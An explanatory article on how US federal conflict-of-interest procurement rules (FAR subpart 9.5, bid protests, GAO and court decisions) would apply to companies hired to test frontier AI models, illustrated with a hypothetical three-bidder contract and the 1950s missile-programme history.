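# Conflict of Interest Rules for Contractors That Assess Frontier AI Models

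## What an organizational conflict of interest is, and how it arises in testing AI models

An organizational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other business or relationships may bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. The term comes from United States procurement law. The rules on it are in *Subpart 9.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for purchases by US federal agencies. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that directs the engineering of a submarine powerplant for the Navy should not supply any of the powerplant's components, because it could then make decisions that favour its own products.

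A similar difficulty arises when an agency hires a company to test AI models. Much of the required expertise is in companies that build such models or work for companies that do.

### Why a government might pay an outsider to test a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that develops such models. To evaluate a model, researchers typically give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluations that measure what a model can do, look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the developer's own safety procedures. A developer may respond to strong hacking or biology skills by making the model refuse certain tasks for the general public, and to lying by postponing the release.

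Labs run many of these tests themselves, but a lab has a commercial interest in a good result, so a government may want independent results. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four ways to develop the tests. A government institute can write them alone, write them jointly with experts under contract, fund third parties to write them independently, or leave them to the AI companies. An institute working alone is the most independent and can use classified information, but it needs a lot of money and staff. The companies have expertise and access to the models, but they also have what Thurnherr and colleagues call a firm conflict of interest in producing favourable evaluations. The researchers also think public bodies are slow to build specialised skills in new fields, and they expect private organizations to conduct many of the tests that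 require flexibility.

US agencies have already turned to outside companies to help test AI models. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing centre for frontier models (later renamed CAISI), chose Scale AI as its first third-party evaluator, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. The two were to develop testing criteria together, and developers could then volunteer their models for Scale to test. The year before, the Defense Department had given Scale a one-year contract to devise a way of testing large language models. In its announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale argued that without outside testers governments would have to build a costly testing operation of their own, which would probably still fall short of demand. Scale had an obvious interest in making that argument,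 but it is fairly plausible given what Thurnherr and colleagues report about where the expertise lies.

### Who does what in a federal purchase

To make a federal purchase, an agency works out what it needs, describes the requirement, publishes a solicitation (an invitation to compete for the work), compares the responses, awards a contract and then oversees the performance. The central official is the contracting officer, who has the authority to enter into, administer and terminate contracts. A company that responds is a bidder, or "offeror" under the definitions in *Part 2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Its offer is a response that would bind it to do the work if the government accepted.

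The firm that wins the contract becomes the prime contractor and may hire subcontractors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines a subcontractor as any firm that provides supplies or services to or for a prime contractor or another subcontractor. This definition is broad enough that it could include a cloud company that rents computers to a testing firm for a government job.

Two businesses are affiliates if one directly or indirectly "controls or can control" the other, or if a third party controls or can control both. This wording matters for AI companies, which often have large minority investors, because the power to control is enough even if it is never used, and the definition specifies no percentage of ownership. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that is still under way, keeps the same test.

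Subpart 9.5 requires the contracting officer to identify conflicts as early as possible and to avoid, neutralize or mitigate the significant ones before awarding the contract. The officer must award the contract to the winning bidder unless a conflict exists that cannot be avoided or mitigated. Before withholding the award for that reason, the officer must notify the company, explain why, and give it a reasonable chance to respond.

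These rules apply only to contracts. The FAR defines a contract as obliging a seller to furnish supplies or services and a buyer to pay for them, and it excludes grants and cooperative agreements. Subpart 9.5 therefore applies if an agency hires a company to run a biology test on a model, but not if the agency gives a university a grant to design the same test, even if the university also takes money from an AI lab.

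### The three kinds of conflict

Under the general definition now in force, a person or company has an organizational conflict of interest if, because of other activities or relationships, it is "unable or potentially unable" to give the government impartial help or advice, its objectivity is or might be otherwise impaired, or it has an unfair competitive advantage. Procurement lawyers usually sort these conflicts into three kinds, which DoD traces to a 1995 decision in a dispute over a health-care contract. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a proposed rule meant to implement a December 2022 statute on these conflicts, defines all three in detail.

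Impaired objectivity is the kind of conflict of interest in which a contractor's judgement could affect its own interests. An example is an AI lab that tests its own model for the government. Suppose the agency wants to know how much the model would help someone break into a computer network. The answer depends partly on how hard the tester tries, since better prompts and supporting software can bring out abilities that even the developer did not expect. A lab that stops after a few simple attempts will report a lower figure than one that keeps going for a month, even if neither falsifies anything. The results must also be interpreted, and Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is difficult to make them mean much outside the specific settings of a test. The agency therefore relies on the tester's judgement about what the results mean, and the lab's interest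 in selling the model could influence that judgement.

Subpart 9.5 has a rule on evaluation services, but it fits this example imperfectly. The rule covers contracts for evaluating offers, and it bars a company from winning one if the company will evaluate its own offers or a competitor's "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". A safety test before a model's release may involve no offer to the government. The 2025 proposal has a closer example, in which a contractor evaluates its own products, an affiliate's or a competitor's for government approval, but the example still assumes that the government is buying those products under an existing contract. The lab could still have a conflict under either text, because the general definition covers any work in which a contractor's objectivity might suffer, and subpart 9.5 allows for conflicts outside the situations it lists. Both texts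 also mention competitors, which matters here because a lab has a reason to be harsh on a rival's model as well as generous to its own.

Biased ground rules arise when a contractor shapes the requirements or criteria of a competition that it may enter. Suppose an agency pays a lab to draft the safety criteria for a later competition to supply models to federal offices. The lab knows that its model reliably refuses dangerous biology questions but leaks private data more often than other models. It drafts a strict threshold for biology and a loose one for privacy. The problem would remain even if its staff sincerely thought biology was the more serious danger, because the proposed definition covers a company that could skew the competition "whether intentionally or not".

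The existing rule for this situation is fairly strict. A contractor that prepares a work statement for a competitive purchase, or helps to prepare it, may not supply the resulting system or services. There are three exceptions:

- the contractor is the only source;
- it took part in the development and design work;
- more than one contractor was involved in preparing the statement.

The last of these could matter a good deal in a field with few companies, since two labs that drafted the criteria together might both remain free to bid. The 2025 definition is also limited, covering only influence that comes from performing a government contract.

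A conflict of interest from unequal access to information arises when government work gives a contractor non-public information that helps it win another contract. In AI testing, this could be a rival's confidential model data, because a tester may need an unreleased model, a description of its safeguards and a list of its known weaknesses. Thurnherr and colleagues note that labs are especially protective of models before release because they want to keep their intellectual property from competitors. If the tester or an affiliate later bids for a government contract against a lab whose model the tester has assessed, it knows things about the lab's product that other bidders do not.

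The proposed definition covers information only if the government provided access to it, other potential bidders cannot get it, and it would help the company win the contract. Access can be indirect, for instance through a former official or another contractor's employee. The definition excludes information that a company gathers through its own market research or private business contacts. A tester that learned a lab's secrets while working for the lab would therefore have no conflict of this kind, though its objectivity might still be in doubt. Subpart 9.5 already requires a contractor that obtains such information through advisory work for the government to agree with the owners to protect it and use it only for the purpose for which it was provided. The contracting officer must collect copies of these agreements.

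### How a conflict differs from bias or corruption

A company can meet any of these definitions without having done anything wrong. It is enough that an entity "has or may have" an interest, or that its objectivity "is or might be" impaired. A conflict is a risk that arises from a company's position. Other laws cover bribery and falsified test results.

One reason for this approach is that the contracting officer has to decide before the award, when there is no test report to check for bias. Bias would also be hard to detect later. If a lab reported that its own model was safe, the agency would have trouble telling whether the report was biased or accurate without repeating the work, and it hired a contractor because it could not easily do the work itself.

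Establishing a conflict requires evidence that the interest exists, but not that the company acted on it. A share register, a list of clients or an earlier government contract can be enough. Under the Federal Register proposal, "mere innuendo and supposition" would not justify disqualifying a bidder, and neither would a claim that a contractor could theoretically act in bad faith. The proposal also distinguishes a conflict from the natural advantage of experience. A company that has done similar work before, or that leads its field, will often write a better bid, which benefits the government. Subpart 9.5 similarly treats the head start a company gains from development work as unavoidable and not unfair.

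An agency that excludes every company with a stake in AI would get more impartial judgement but perhaps much less expertise. That is why subpart 9.5 calls for the officer to use common sense and sound discretion in deciding whether a significant conflict exists and what to do about it.

### Three candidates for one testing contract

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the trade-off, an agency wants a contractor to test three developers' models before deployment, and three companies bid for the work. Lab A built one of the three models. Cloud Firm B owns 15 percent of Lab A and runs Lab A's model on its own computers for paying customers. Tester C builds no models but earns 60 percent of its revenue from labs.

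Lab A would be judging its own product and two competitors' products, and it would see the competitors' confidential data. The contracting officer would have to decide whether any safeguard could make that acceptable. Lab A might offer to test only the other two models and leave its own to a subcontractor with no conflict, but it would still be assessing its competitors.

The officer has to decide how far Cloud Firm B shares Lab A's interests. If B can control Lab A, the two are affiliates, and Lab A's model is treated much like B's own product. B owns only 15 percent of Lab A, but a board seat or rights in the hosting agreement could give it more power than that share suggests. Even without control, B may have a conflict, because it gains when Lab A's shares rise and when customers use the hosted model, and the 2025 definition of impaired objectivity includes a company's own "financial or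 other interests". The officer must therefore decide whether a minority stake and a hosting business are together enough to create a conflict.

Tester C has no model to protect, but it depends on continuing demand from AI companies. Thurnherr and colleagues say that this dependence gives third-party testers an incentive to produce favourable assessments and keep their customers. In the nearest example in subpart 9.5, a contractor that helps a regulator process licence applications should not consult for any applicant during that work or for a reasonable period afterwards. But the agency in the hypothetical might not regulate anyone, and C's clients might not include the three developers. The officer must therefore decide whether dependence on an industry impairs objectivity in the same way as dependence on a particular client, and whether 60 percent is too much. An officer who turned down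 all three bidders would need to find a fourth or have the agency's own staff run the tests.

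## 1954 to 1984: from the missile programme to the federal rule against judging one's own work

The US Air Force also had trouble finding impartial experts in 1954, when it set out to build an intercontinental missile. It hired a technical adviser and forbade the adviser to build the hardware. Within five years Congress was investigating the arrangement, mainly because of who owned the adviser. The resulting disputes shaped the rules that a contracting officer would apply to Lab A today.

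### Ramo-Wooldridge and the ban on hardware

In February 1954 a panel of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force that its missile programme needed a radical reorganization. The panel wanted an unusually competent group of scientists and engineers to take technical control of everything, including the work of Convair, the aircraft company developing the Atlas missile. The Air Force had no such group on its staff. In July another committee under von Neumann concluded that no aircraft company had enough scientific depth either, according to a review by the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee (1960).

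The Air Force gave the work to a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge. The company would do the systems engineering, which means working out how a system's parts should fit together and checking that they do. It would also give the manufacturers technical direction. In return, it could not develop or produce the missile or any of its components. The programme's field commander argued in August 1954 that a company with no motive to sell missiles would give objective technical advice. He also expected it to attract leading scientists more easily than the established aircraft companies could.

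Atlas and a second missile, Thor, flew successfully before the end of 1957, well ahead of the panel's forecast, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), a study for Congress. The ban on hardware did not apply to Ramo-Wooldridge's financial backer, Thompson Products, which supplied parts to car and aircraft makers. In 1958 the two companies merged to form TRW, and the missile division, by then called Space Technology Laboratories (STL), became a wholly owned subsidiary. STL directed the missile programme and saw manufacturers' confidential data, while its parent company faced no comparable ban on selling missile parts. Cloud Firm B in the hypothetical case poses a similar problem, because it would profit from Lab A's success even if a contract restricted only Lab A.

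Committees in both houses of Congress investigated between 1957 and 1959. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning STL into a non-profit, but TRW did not want to give it up. The Air Force therefore asked a group of private citizens to set up a separate non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, which began work in the summer of 1960.

The Management Study Committee, which the Air Force had appointed, reached a similar view early that year. It thought the 1954 arrangement had worked extremely well but recommended that any future adviser in such a privileged position be "basically non-competitive". It defined competition broadly, to include experimental systems and new technical approaches as well as finished hardware. By that standard, a frontier lab would be a competitor even if it sold nothing to the government. The committee had some stake in the outcome. Its members included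 men from Hughes Aircraft and Bendix Aviation, and it recommended that industry eventually take over the detailed direction of missile projects, which could have created work for companies like theirs.

The Air Force had some reason to think that only full separation would satisfy the critics. In 1948 it had moved Project RAND, a research programme on intercontinental warfare, out of Douglas Aircraft and into a new non-profit corporation because of concern about conflicts of interest, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers*. In 1957 it hired Melpar, a company that sold test equipment to the Defense Department, to run an office that studied future weapons. Melpar tried to separate the office's staff physically and organizationally from the rest of the company, an early example of a firewall (a barrier to the flow of information within a company). Other companies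 and one of the Air Force's commands objected anyway, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and within a year a non-profit had taken over the work.

### Research centres with nothing to sell

Aerospace is what the government now calls a federally funded research and development centre. Such a centre accepts restrictions that an ordinary contractor would refuse. It does not make a profit, compete for federal work, serve commercial clients or manufacture products. In exchange, it gets a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors it and access to sensitive data. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires it to be free from organizational conflicts of interest and to disclose its affairs to the agency.

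The Air Force kept most of its experts when it made this change. Aerospace had 15 staff after its first month and more than 1,700 after six months, three quarters of them from STL. An AI testing centre would probably also have to recruit from the companies whose models it tested. The Air Force also added clauses to the manufacturers' contracts that gave Aerospace access to their facilities, employees and information. Similar rights would make an AI testing centre less dependent on the labs' willingness to share, but the government could put such clauses only in contracts that the labs wanted.

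A government that relies on a centre still needs experts of its own. In 1961 President Kennedy appointed a committee under his budget director, David Bell, to examine the use of contractors for research and technical advice. Its April 1962 report, which became known as the Bell Report, supported continued heavy use of contractors, according to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), but warned that the government needed enough competence to prevent contractors' technical advice from becoming, in practice, the government's decision. Contractors were also competing with government laboratories for scarce scientists, so the committee recommended higher federal salaries. The warning about competence applies to an agency that cannot check an AI tester's work itself.

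Bell's committee thought that non-profit organizations could give objective advice "if strongly led", but non-profit status does not guarantee objectivity. In the early 1960s the Institute for Defense Analyses, another of these centres, had employees on loan from industry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later examined how the Defense Department protected the centres' objectivity. Its *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) describes the controls as "sparse and inadequate". The department largely left safeguards to the offices that sponsored each centre, and some were more rigorous than others. The auditors also found that the centres' trustees had many ties to private industry.

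The restrictions also have to last. In the 1990s Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large for-profit contractor, tried to buy Aerospace. Aerospace's president told Washington Technology (1997) that companies including TRW and Hughes objected because they had shared proprietary information with Aerospace for many years. He had supported the merger but no longer saw any way to solve the conflict. The companies had given their secrets to an organization that could not compete with them, and a sale would have turned it into a rival. The same problem could arise if a lab bought an independent AI tester that had examined other labs' models.

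### From the 1963 directive to subpart 9.5

The Air Force had dealt with each of these conflicts separately. In 1963 the Defense Department issued a directive with general rules on organizational conflicts of interest, the forerunner of the present federal rules. The House Committee on Government Operations (1963), whose subcommittee had criticized the TRW arrangement, held hearings that spring on how the Defense Department and NASA were responding to the Bell Report. It also published a report, *Avoiding conflicts of interest in defense contracting and employment* (1963).

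In 1983 the government issued the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a common rulebook for civilian and defence agencies. It took effect in 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*. The conflict rules in subpart 9.5 have changed fairly little since then. Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the text before and after the 2025 overhaul, shows mostly small edits such as "must" in place of "shall". Koses's memorandum *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9* (2025) applied the edited text to General Services Administration purchases from November 2025.

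Subpart 9.5 has four general rules:

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.505-1: systems engineering and technical direction | A contractor directs the engineering of a system without overall responsibility for developing or producing it | The contractor may not supply the system or its major components, or work for a company that does | Up to the whole life of the system |
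| 9.505-2: specifications and work statements | A contractor writes complete specifications for existing products, or helps to prepare a work statement, for a competitive purchase | The contractor may not supply what the agency then buys | For specifications, at least the length of the initial production contract; for work statements, a reasonable fixed term |
| 9.505-3: evaluation services | A contractor would evaluate its own offers or a competitor's | The agency may not award the contract without proper safeguards for objectivity | The rule sets no period |
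| 9.505-4: proprietary information | A contractor obtains other companies' proprietary information while advising or assisting the government | The contractor must protect the information and use it only for its original purpose | As long as the information remains proprietary |

When a contract restricts a company's future work, the officer must include a clause that ends the restriction on a specific date or after an identifiable event.

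### How the four rules apply to Lab A

The rule on systems engineering closely fits Ramo-Wooldridge's position, but it would probably not apply to Lab A's bid to test three developers' models. The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines systems engineering as a combination of "substantially all" of five activities: determining specifications, resolving problems where parts of a system meet, developing test requirements, evaluating test data and supervising design. Lab A would do only two of these, developing tests and evaluating the results. It also would not give technical direction, which includes writing work statements and directing other contractors.

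The rule would apply if an agency hired Lab A to oversee other companies building a government AI system. Lab A could not then supply a model for that system, but it could supply one for a different system. In the regulation's example, an agency cancels a system and later replaces it with a fundamentally different one under another technical director, and the first director may supply the replacement. It is unclear how different a new AI system would have to be, and labs release new models every few months. Congress set stricter limits for major weapons in 2009, but those do not cover ordinary AI purchases.

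Lab A is more likely to come under the rule on specifications and work statements. In the closest example, an agency pays a company to write specifications and performance criteria for computer equipment, and the company must then stay out of the "initial follow-on" purchase of hardware. If Lab A wrote the safety thresholds for an agency's purchase of AI models, it should similarly stay out of the first purchase. It might be able to compete for the next one a year or two later, under thresholds it had helped set.

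A test report could have the same effect without containing formal specifications, because the rule also covers material that leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement. Suppose Lab A's report recommends that federal chatbots refuse at least 95 percent of dangerous biology questions, and the agency copies this figure into its next solicitation. The regulation gives a similar example, in which a contractor may not teach a training curriculum that it suggested and the agency adopted. Lab A could argue that its recommendation did not lead predictably to a purchase, especially if the agency had no plans to buy anything when it ordered the tests.

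The regulation also makes an exception for companies that represent their industry. In its example, two manufacturers work on specifications on behalf of a trade association, under government supervision and control, and both may supply the product. Several frontier labs could therefore help write testing standards through an industry body and still sell models under those standards. This seems reasonable if the supervising officials understand the subject well enough to notice a requirement that favours the labs, but otherwise their supervision will offer little protection.

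The rule on evaluation services covers only offers, so it would arguably apply if Lab A's scores helped decide which of the three models the agency bought. Even then, it would not forbid Lab A from judging its own model. It requires safeguards but does not define them, which leaves far more room for negotiation than the Air Force left Ramo-Wooldridge in 1954.

Lab A would also have to sign agreements with the two rival developers under the rule on proprietary information. The rule does not protect information that a company provides voluntarily without limiting its use, so a developer that volunteers its model for testing should set those limits in writing. The agreements would not stop Lab A from competing with the rivals afterwards. In the regulation's example, a company that studies other firms' laser research may still sell lasers to the government as long as it does not use what it learned.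 That condition would be hard to enforce, because Lab A's engineers could not easily forget how a rival protects its model.

### The exception for development contractors

The rule on work statements exempts contractors that took part in development and design, because agencies normally hire the firms with the most advanced work in a field, and these firms naturally design around what they already know. They can also start production earlier than a newcomer. In one example, a company that develops new electronic equipment and writes the specifications as a result may then supply the equipment.

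This would clearly protect Lab A in some cases. If an agency paid it to develop a model for analysing satellite images, Lab A could write specifications based on that work and then bid to supply the finished system.

The case is harder if Lab A develops a general-purpose model with its own money and an agency later pays it to write the criteria for buying a chatbot. Lab A could argue that it has taken part in the development work, since the exception does not require government funding. The regulation's rocket fuel example gives this argument some support. In that example, a company that "has not developed the particular fuels" defines their characteristics and may not then supply them. The answer might be different for a company that had developed them.

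The example about computer equipment supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the agency is buying commercial hardware, which the manufacturer has presumably developed itself. If private development were enough for the exception, the ban would rarely apply to the manufacturers with the most reason to skew the specifications. A general-purpose chatbot is more like commercial hardware than a specially developed fuel, so the exception probably should not protect Lab A here. But the wording is loose enough that an officer who wanted Lab A's expertise could defend applying the exception.

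On either reading, the exception does not cover testing. It is part of the rule on specifications and work statements, and it excuses a competitive advantage. Lab A's knowledge of its own model might help it find faults that an outsider would miss, but Lab A would still have a financial reason not to report them.

### Product testers and the benefit of fewer competitors

Another part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *9.202 Policy*, deals more directly with product testers. An agency sometimes sets a qualification requirement, meaning a product must pass certain tests before its maker can win a contract. If the agency hires a contractor to run those tests, it must choose one that would not expect to benefit "from an absence of additional qualified sources". The contractor must also respect any restrictions the maker places on its technical data.

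This rule would clearly exclude Lab A, which would have fewer competitors for government work if its two rivals failed the tests. Cloud Firm B might also have to withdraw, because its shares in Lab A could gain value if those rivals failed. Tester C could accept the contract, since it has no reason to want fewer labs. The rule addresses only testers that might be too harsh, so it would not deal with C's incentive to please its customers.

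The rule applies only when an agency sets a formal qualification requirement for something it intends to buy, so a general study of a model's dangers would not trigger it. It also covers only testers under contract to the agency, although the agency may approve other testing services. The underlying statute is weaker than the regulation because it requires a disinterested tester only "to the extent possible", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. An agency may also waive the rule for up to two years if it decides that specifying the standards in advance would be unreasonable. An agency could easily decide this about AI models, since researchers are still working out how to measure many of their dangers.

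### What the officer could do about Lab A

If the agency only wants a safety assessment and has no plans to buy a model, the rules that ban supply outright probably do not apply to Lab A. The officer would have to rely on the general principle behind subpart 9.5, which is to prevent "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment". Before inviting bids, the officer would send the chief of the contracting office a written analysis of the conflict and a proposed solution. If no solution worked, a senior official could still waive the rules.

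The usual solution is a limitation on future contracting, which bars a company from certain later work. This worked for Ramo-Wooldridge because it had no missile to sell, and once the Air Force had ruled out future sales, the company itself had little to gain from biased advice. Lab A already sells a model, and most of its customers may be private companies. Even if the agency banned it from all federal sales for five years, Lab A would still want its model to get a good safety report. The officer would therefore have to keep Lab A away from tests of its own model, and possibly of its competitors' models.

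### Stricter laws for nuclear and energy contracts

Subpart 9.5 does not apply to purchases covered by an agency's own conflict statute. Congress passed such statutes in the late 1970s for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department. These statutes require companies that want research, evaluation or technical support contracts to disclose any relationships that might affect their impartiality or give them an unfair advantage.

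The main difference is that subpart 9.5 normally requires the officer to award the contract, while the nuclear and energy statutes forbid the agency to award it until the agency finds that a conflict is unlikely or that the contract's terms have avoided it. If the agency cannot make either finding, it may award the contract only if it decides that the contract is in the best interests of the United States and adds terms to reduce the conflict.

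This would matter if the Energy Department hired a company to test AI models. The statute covers evaluation work in general, so the department could not exempt a safety test merely because no one was making an offer. Lab A would have to disclose that it sold one of the three models, and the department could hardly call a conflict unlikely after that. The department would have to remove Lab A from the conflicted tests or justify the contract as in the national interest. It could also give the work to one of its federally funded research centres, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory, but would then have to check that centre's ties to AI companies.

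## Since 1995: bid protests as the main enforcement, and their weakness when competitors are few

Subpart 9.5 leaves the decision about a conflict to the contracting officer and creates no inspector to check it. Companies that lost the contract do most of the checking. They have a financial reason to look for mistakes and often know something about the winner's other business. A losing company can file a bid protest (a legal challenge to a federal purchase) with GAO, or it can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, a federal trial court.

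Bid protests work best as enforcement when several independent companies want the contract. But few companies can test frontier models, and many of them have business ties to one another.

### The health-care contract behind the three kinds of conflict

The usual division of conflicts into three kinds comes from GAO's decision in a bid protest, *Aetna Government Health Plans, Inc.; Foundation Health Federal Services, Inc* (1995). A Defense Department office wanted a company to manage health care for military families in California and Hawaii, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. A consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, helped the office write the solicitation and assess the bidders' costs. In 1994 one bidder, QualMed, chose a mental health subcontractor that had the same parent company as Lewin-VHI, so Lewin-VHI was helping to decide whether its own affiliate would get a subcontract worth about $183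 million.

The parent company's lawyer sent the agency a mitigation plan, a set of measures for reducing the conflict. The plan omitted the dollar value of the subcontract and the fact that the two affiliates' boards had three of their four members in common. It stated that the affiliates shared no officers, although they had the same corporate secretary. The agency's lawyer first looked at the plan on 29 March and approved it the next day by leaving a message. He trusted the companies and checked none of the facts. The agency then chose QualMed over another bidder, Foundation Health, in what it regarded as essentially a tie. Lewin-VHI's judgement of the costs significantly influenced the choice.

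GAO sustained (upheld) the protests. It found no evidence that Lewin-VHI's employees had been biased, but in its view the protesters needed only facts showing that a conflict existed. GAO would then presume harm unless the agency had avoided or adequately reduced the conflict. For this kind of conflict, GAO also treated a company and its affiliates as one, and it considered barriers between their employees "virtually irrelevant". It found it unreasonable on its face to let the conflicted companies describe and resolve their own conflict. It recommended that the agency end QualMed's contract and give the work to Foundation.

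This reasoning would help a company that lost a testing contract to Lab A in the hypothetical case. The company could show that Lab A sells one of the models, without having to prove that Lab A inflated the scores. GAO also gave weight to how subjective the cost evaluation was, since it depended on whether a bidder had persuaded the evaluators. Deciding how hard to push a model in a test, and what the result means, takes at least as much judgement.

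### "Hard facts" and deference to the contracting officer

Between 2009 and 2011, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, decided three cases that gave contracting officers considerable protection from protests.

In the first, the Federal Circuit's *Axiom Resource Management, Inc. v. United States* (2009), Lockheed had won a contract to help manage the military's health programme. The incumbent, Axiom, argued that the work would give Lockheed inside information for later competitions. The contracting officer accepted Lockheed's mitigation plan and barred the company from bidding for some future work. The trial judge did not trust the officer to enforce the plan and wanted an outside auditor to report on compliance every year. When the government refused, she blocked the contract's renewal.

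The appeals court reversed her decision. It held that a court may overturn an officer's judgement about a conflict only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and that courts must presume officials will do their duty. Two former officials of the health programme, produced by Axiom, thought the conflict was serious, but their disagreement did not make the officer's judgement unreasonable. Expert disagreement would be easy to find in AI testing, where researchers still dispute what many tests measure, so a court would probably uphold the decision of an officer who chose one respectable view.

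The second case concerned support services for the Energy Department office that transports nuclear weapons. The winner's subcontractor was the incumbent, and a losing bidder complained that both companies had inside information. The contracting officer found that the information was out of date, irrelevant or offset by what the agency had given everyone. In *PAI Corp. v. United States* (2010), the Federal Circuit upheld her decision because the protester had not identified "hard facts" to support its suspicion of a conflict. The court also held that an officer must resolve only *significant* potential conflicts and need not write an analysis of the others.

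The court defined a significant conflict as one that gives a bidder a substantial and unfair competitive advantage through information that others may not have. This definition suits disputes about inside information but fits impaired objectivity poorly. If Lab A wins a testing contract fairly and then tests its own model leniently, it has gained no advantage in that competition. An officer who applied the court's words literally could call the conflict insignificant, though a protester would have a good counterargument in GAO's treatment of Lewin-VHI.

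### Why the courts rejected GAO's view of Turner

The third case arose from a $333 million Army hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia. The Army hired a joint venture to prepare the design requirements and help review the bids. AECOM, a large engineering company, owned one member of the joint venture. During the procurement, AECOM was trying to buy Ellerbe Becket, a design firm whose work made up about 1.5 percent of Turner Construction's bid.

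AECOM's first talks with Ellerbe Becket ended in November 2008, and the joint venture sent the Army its draft requirements in December. The final version was ready by April 2009. AECOM reopened the talks in May, and Turner won the contract in September. AECOM and Ellerbe Becket announced their merger in late October, and the two losing bidders protested soon after.

GAO sustained one of the protests on two grounds, unequal access to information and biased ground rules. It assumed that AECOM's employees on the project had used email. It saw no evidence of specific efforts to keep other employees from seeing those messages, so it thought there was no reasonable basis for assuming that the information had not reached Ellerbe Becket. It also thought that AECOM's knowledge of the Army's requirements could have helped Turner. GAO recommended a new competition without Turner, and the Army agreed.

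Turner sued, and in *Turner Construction Co., Inc. v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit agreed with the trial court that GAO's recommendation was irrational. The contracting officer had collected 42 declarations and written a 150-page report that compared the dates of the merger talks with those of the changes to the requirements. She found that any information AECOM might have seen had no competitive value and had gone to all the bidders anyway. GAO had barely addressed her findings. It had pointed to people who might have had access to unidentified information, which the courts did not count as a hard fact. The Army restored Turner's contract.

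GAO and the courts disagreed partly about who loses when the evidence is incomplete. GAO had faulted the companies for lacking proven barriers, while the courts wanted the protesters to point to specific information with competitive value. The courts' approach keeps a winner from losing a contract over a rumour, but it also makes a hidden flow of information very difficult to challenge.

The courts also accepted a report that the officer wrote after the protests began, so an officer who gave little thought to a conflict before the award may be able to repair the record later. The trial court looked for a direct financial benefit between companies and dismissed an "attenuated or potential" one. Cloud Firm B could argue that any benefit from its 15 percent stake in Lab A is also attenuated or potential, but shares that B already owns are a more direct interest than a merger that might never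 happen.

### When protests about conflicts still succeed

After Turner, GAO continued to sustain protests when an agency had not properly investigated a conflict. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Sustains Organizational Conflict of Interest Protest of Veterans Affairs Task Order* (2016) describes a successful protest against an award to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, where the agency had not adequately considered the firm's related work under the same programme. But if the agency has given the conflict meaningful consideration, GAO requires clear evidence that the agency's conclusion was unreasonable. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) considers protests against such an analysis difficult to win.

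A case about Army cybersecurity is closer to AI testing. In 2025 the Army ordered technical support for its Global Cyber Center from Peraton, which was already supporting the Army Cyber Command under a related order. A competitor, DirectViz, argued that the two roles would impair Peraton's objectivity, that Peraton had not disclosed the conflict and that the Army had not investigated it meaningfully. GAO sustained the protest. *Conflict Confirmed*, a commentary by the law firm Pillsbury, calls this outcome rare. Such outcomes may have become slightly less rare. *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026), by the law firm Ward & Berry, counts three successful protests of this kind within about six months, which is still few given that GAO receives more than 1,500 cases a year.

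GAO's *Viderity Inc.--Costs* (2026) shows how an agency's inquiry can fail at a basic step. The dispute concerned a personal conflict of interest, meaning one that belongs to an individual. Viderity lost an order for communications work to Bixal and alleged that one of the agency's evaluators had been a consultant for Bixal. The contracting officer asked the evaluator, who denied it, and the agency reported that there was no conflict without asking Bixal. Six days later, Bixal told the agency that it had a purchase order for her consulting services.

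GAO found the inquiry unreasonable and recommended that the agency pay Viderity's costs for that part of the protest. Viderity had also wanted the agency to exclude Bixal, but GAO dismissed that request as premature because the agency was still investigating and Bixal might not win again. An officer checking Tester C's independence should similarly ask both C and the labs what the labs pay C.

### How a protest would work against Lab A

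Suppose the officer gives the testing contract to Lab A, and Tester C wants to challenge the award at GAO. C must first be an "interested party", meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the award. A company that would have no chance of getting the contract even if it won the protest normally does not qualify, so if C ranked third behind Lab A and Cloud Firm B, it might have to show that B should not get the contract either.

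C must also act quickly. It has to object to the terms of a solicitation before bids are due. For most other complaints, it has ten days from when it knew, or should have known, the basis for the protest, although a required debriefing (a meeting or letter in which the agency explains its decision) can move the starting date. This is little time to find out who owns, funds or supplies a competitor. A public merger announcement helped the protesters in the Turner case.

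The agency must normally suspend work under the contract if GAO notifies it of the protest soon enough, usually within ten days after the award or five days after a required debriefing, whichever is later. The agency can override this automatic stay for urgent reasons or in the best interests of the United States. It has about a month to answer the protest with a report and the relevant documents, and C can comment on them. GAO must decide within 100 days, and it decides nearly all cases on paper. It held hearings in only three cases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 (GAO 2025).

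If C wins, GAO can recommend that the agency reconsider the conflict, reevaluate the bids, hold a new competition or end Lab A's contract. It can also recommend that the agency pay C's costs. When choosing what to recommend, GAO considers how serious the mistake was, how much work the winner has done, the cost to the government and the effect on the agency's mission. Unlike GAO, the Court of Federal Claims can issue binding orders.

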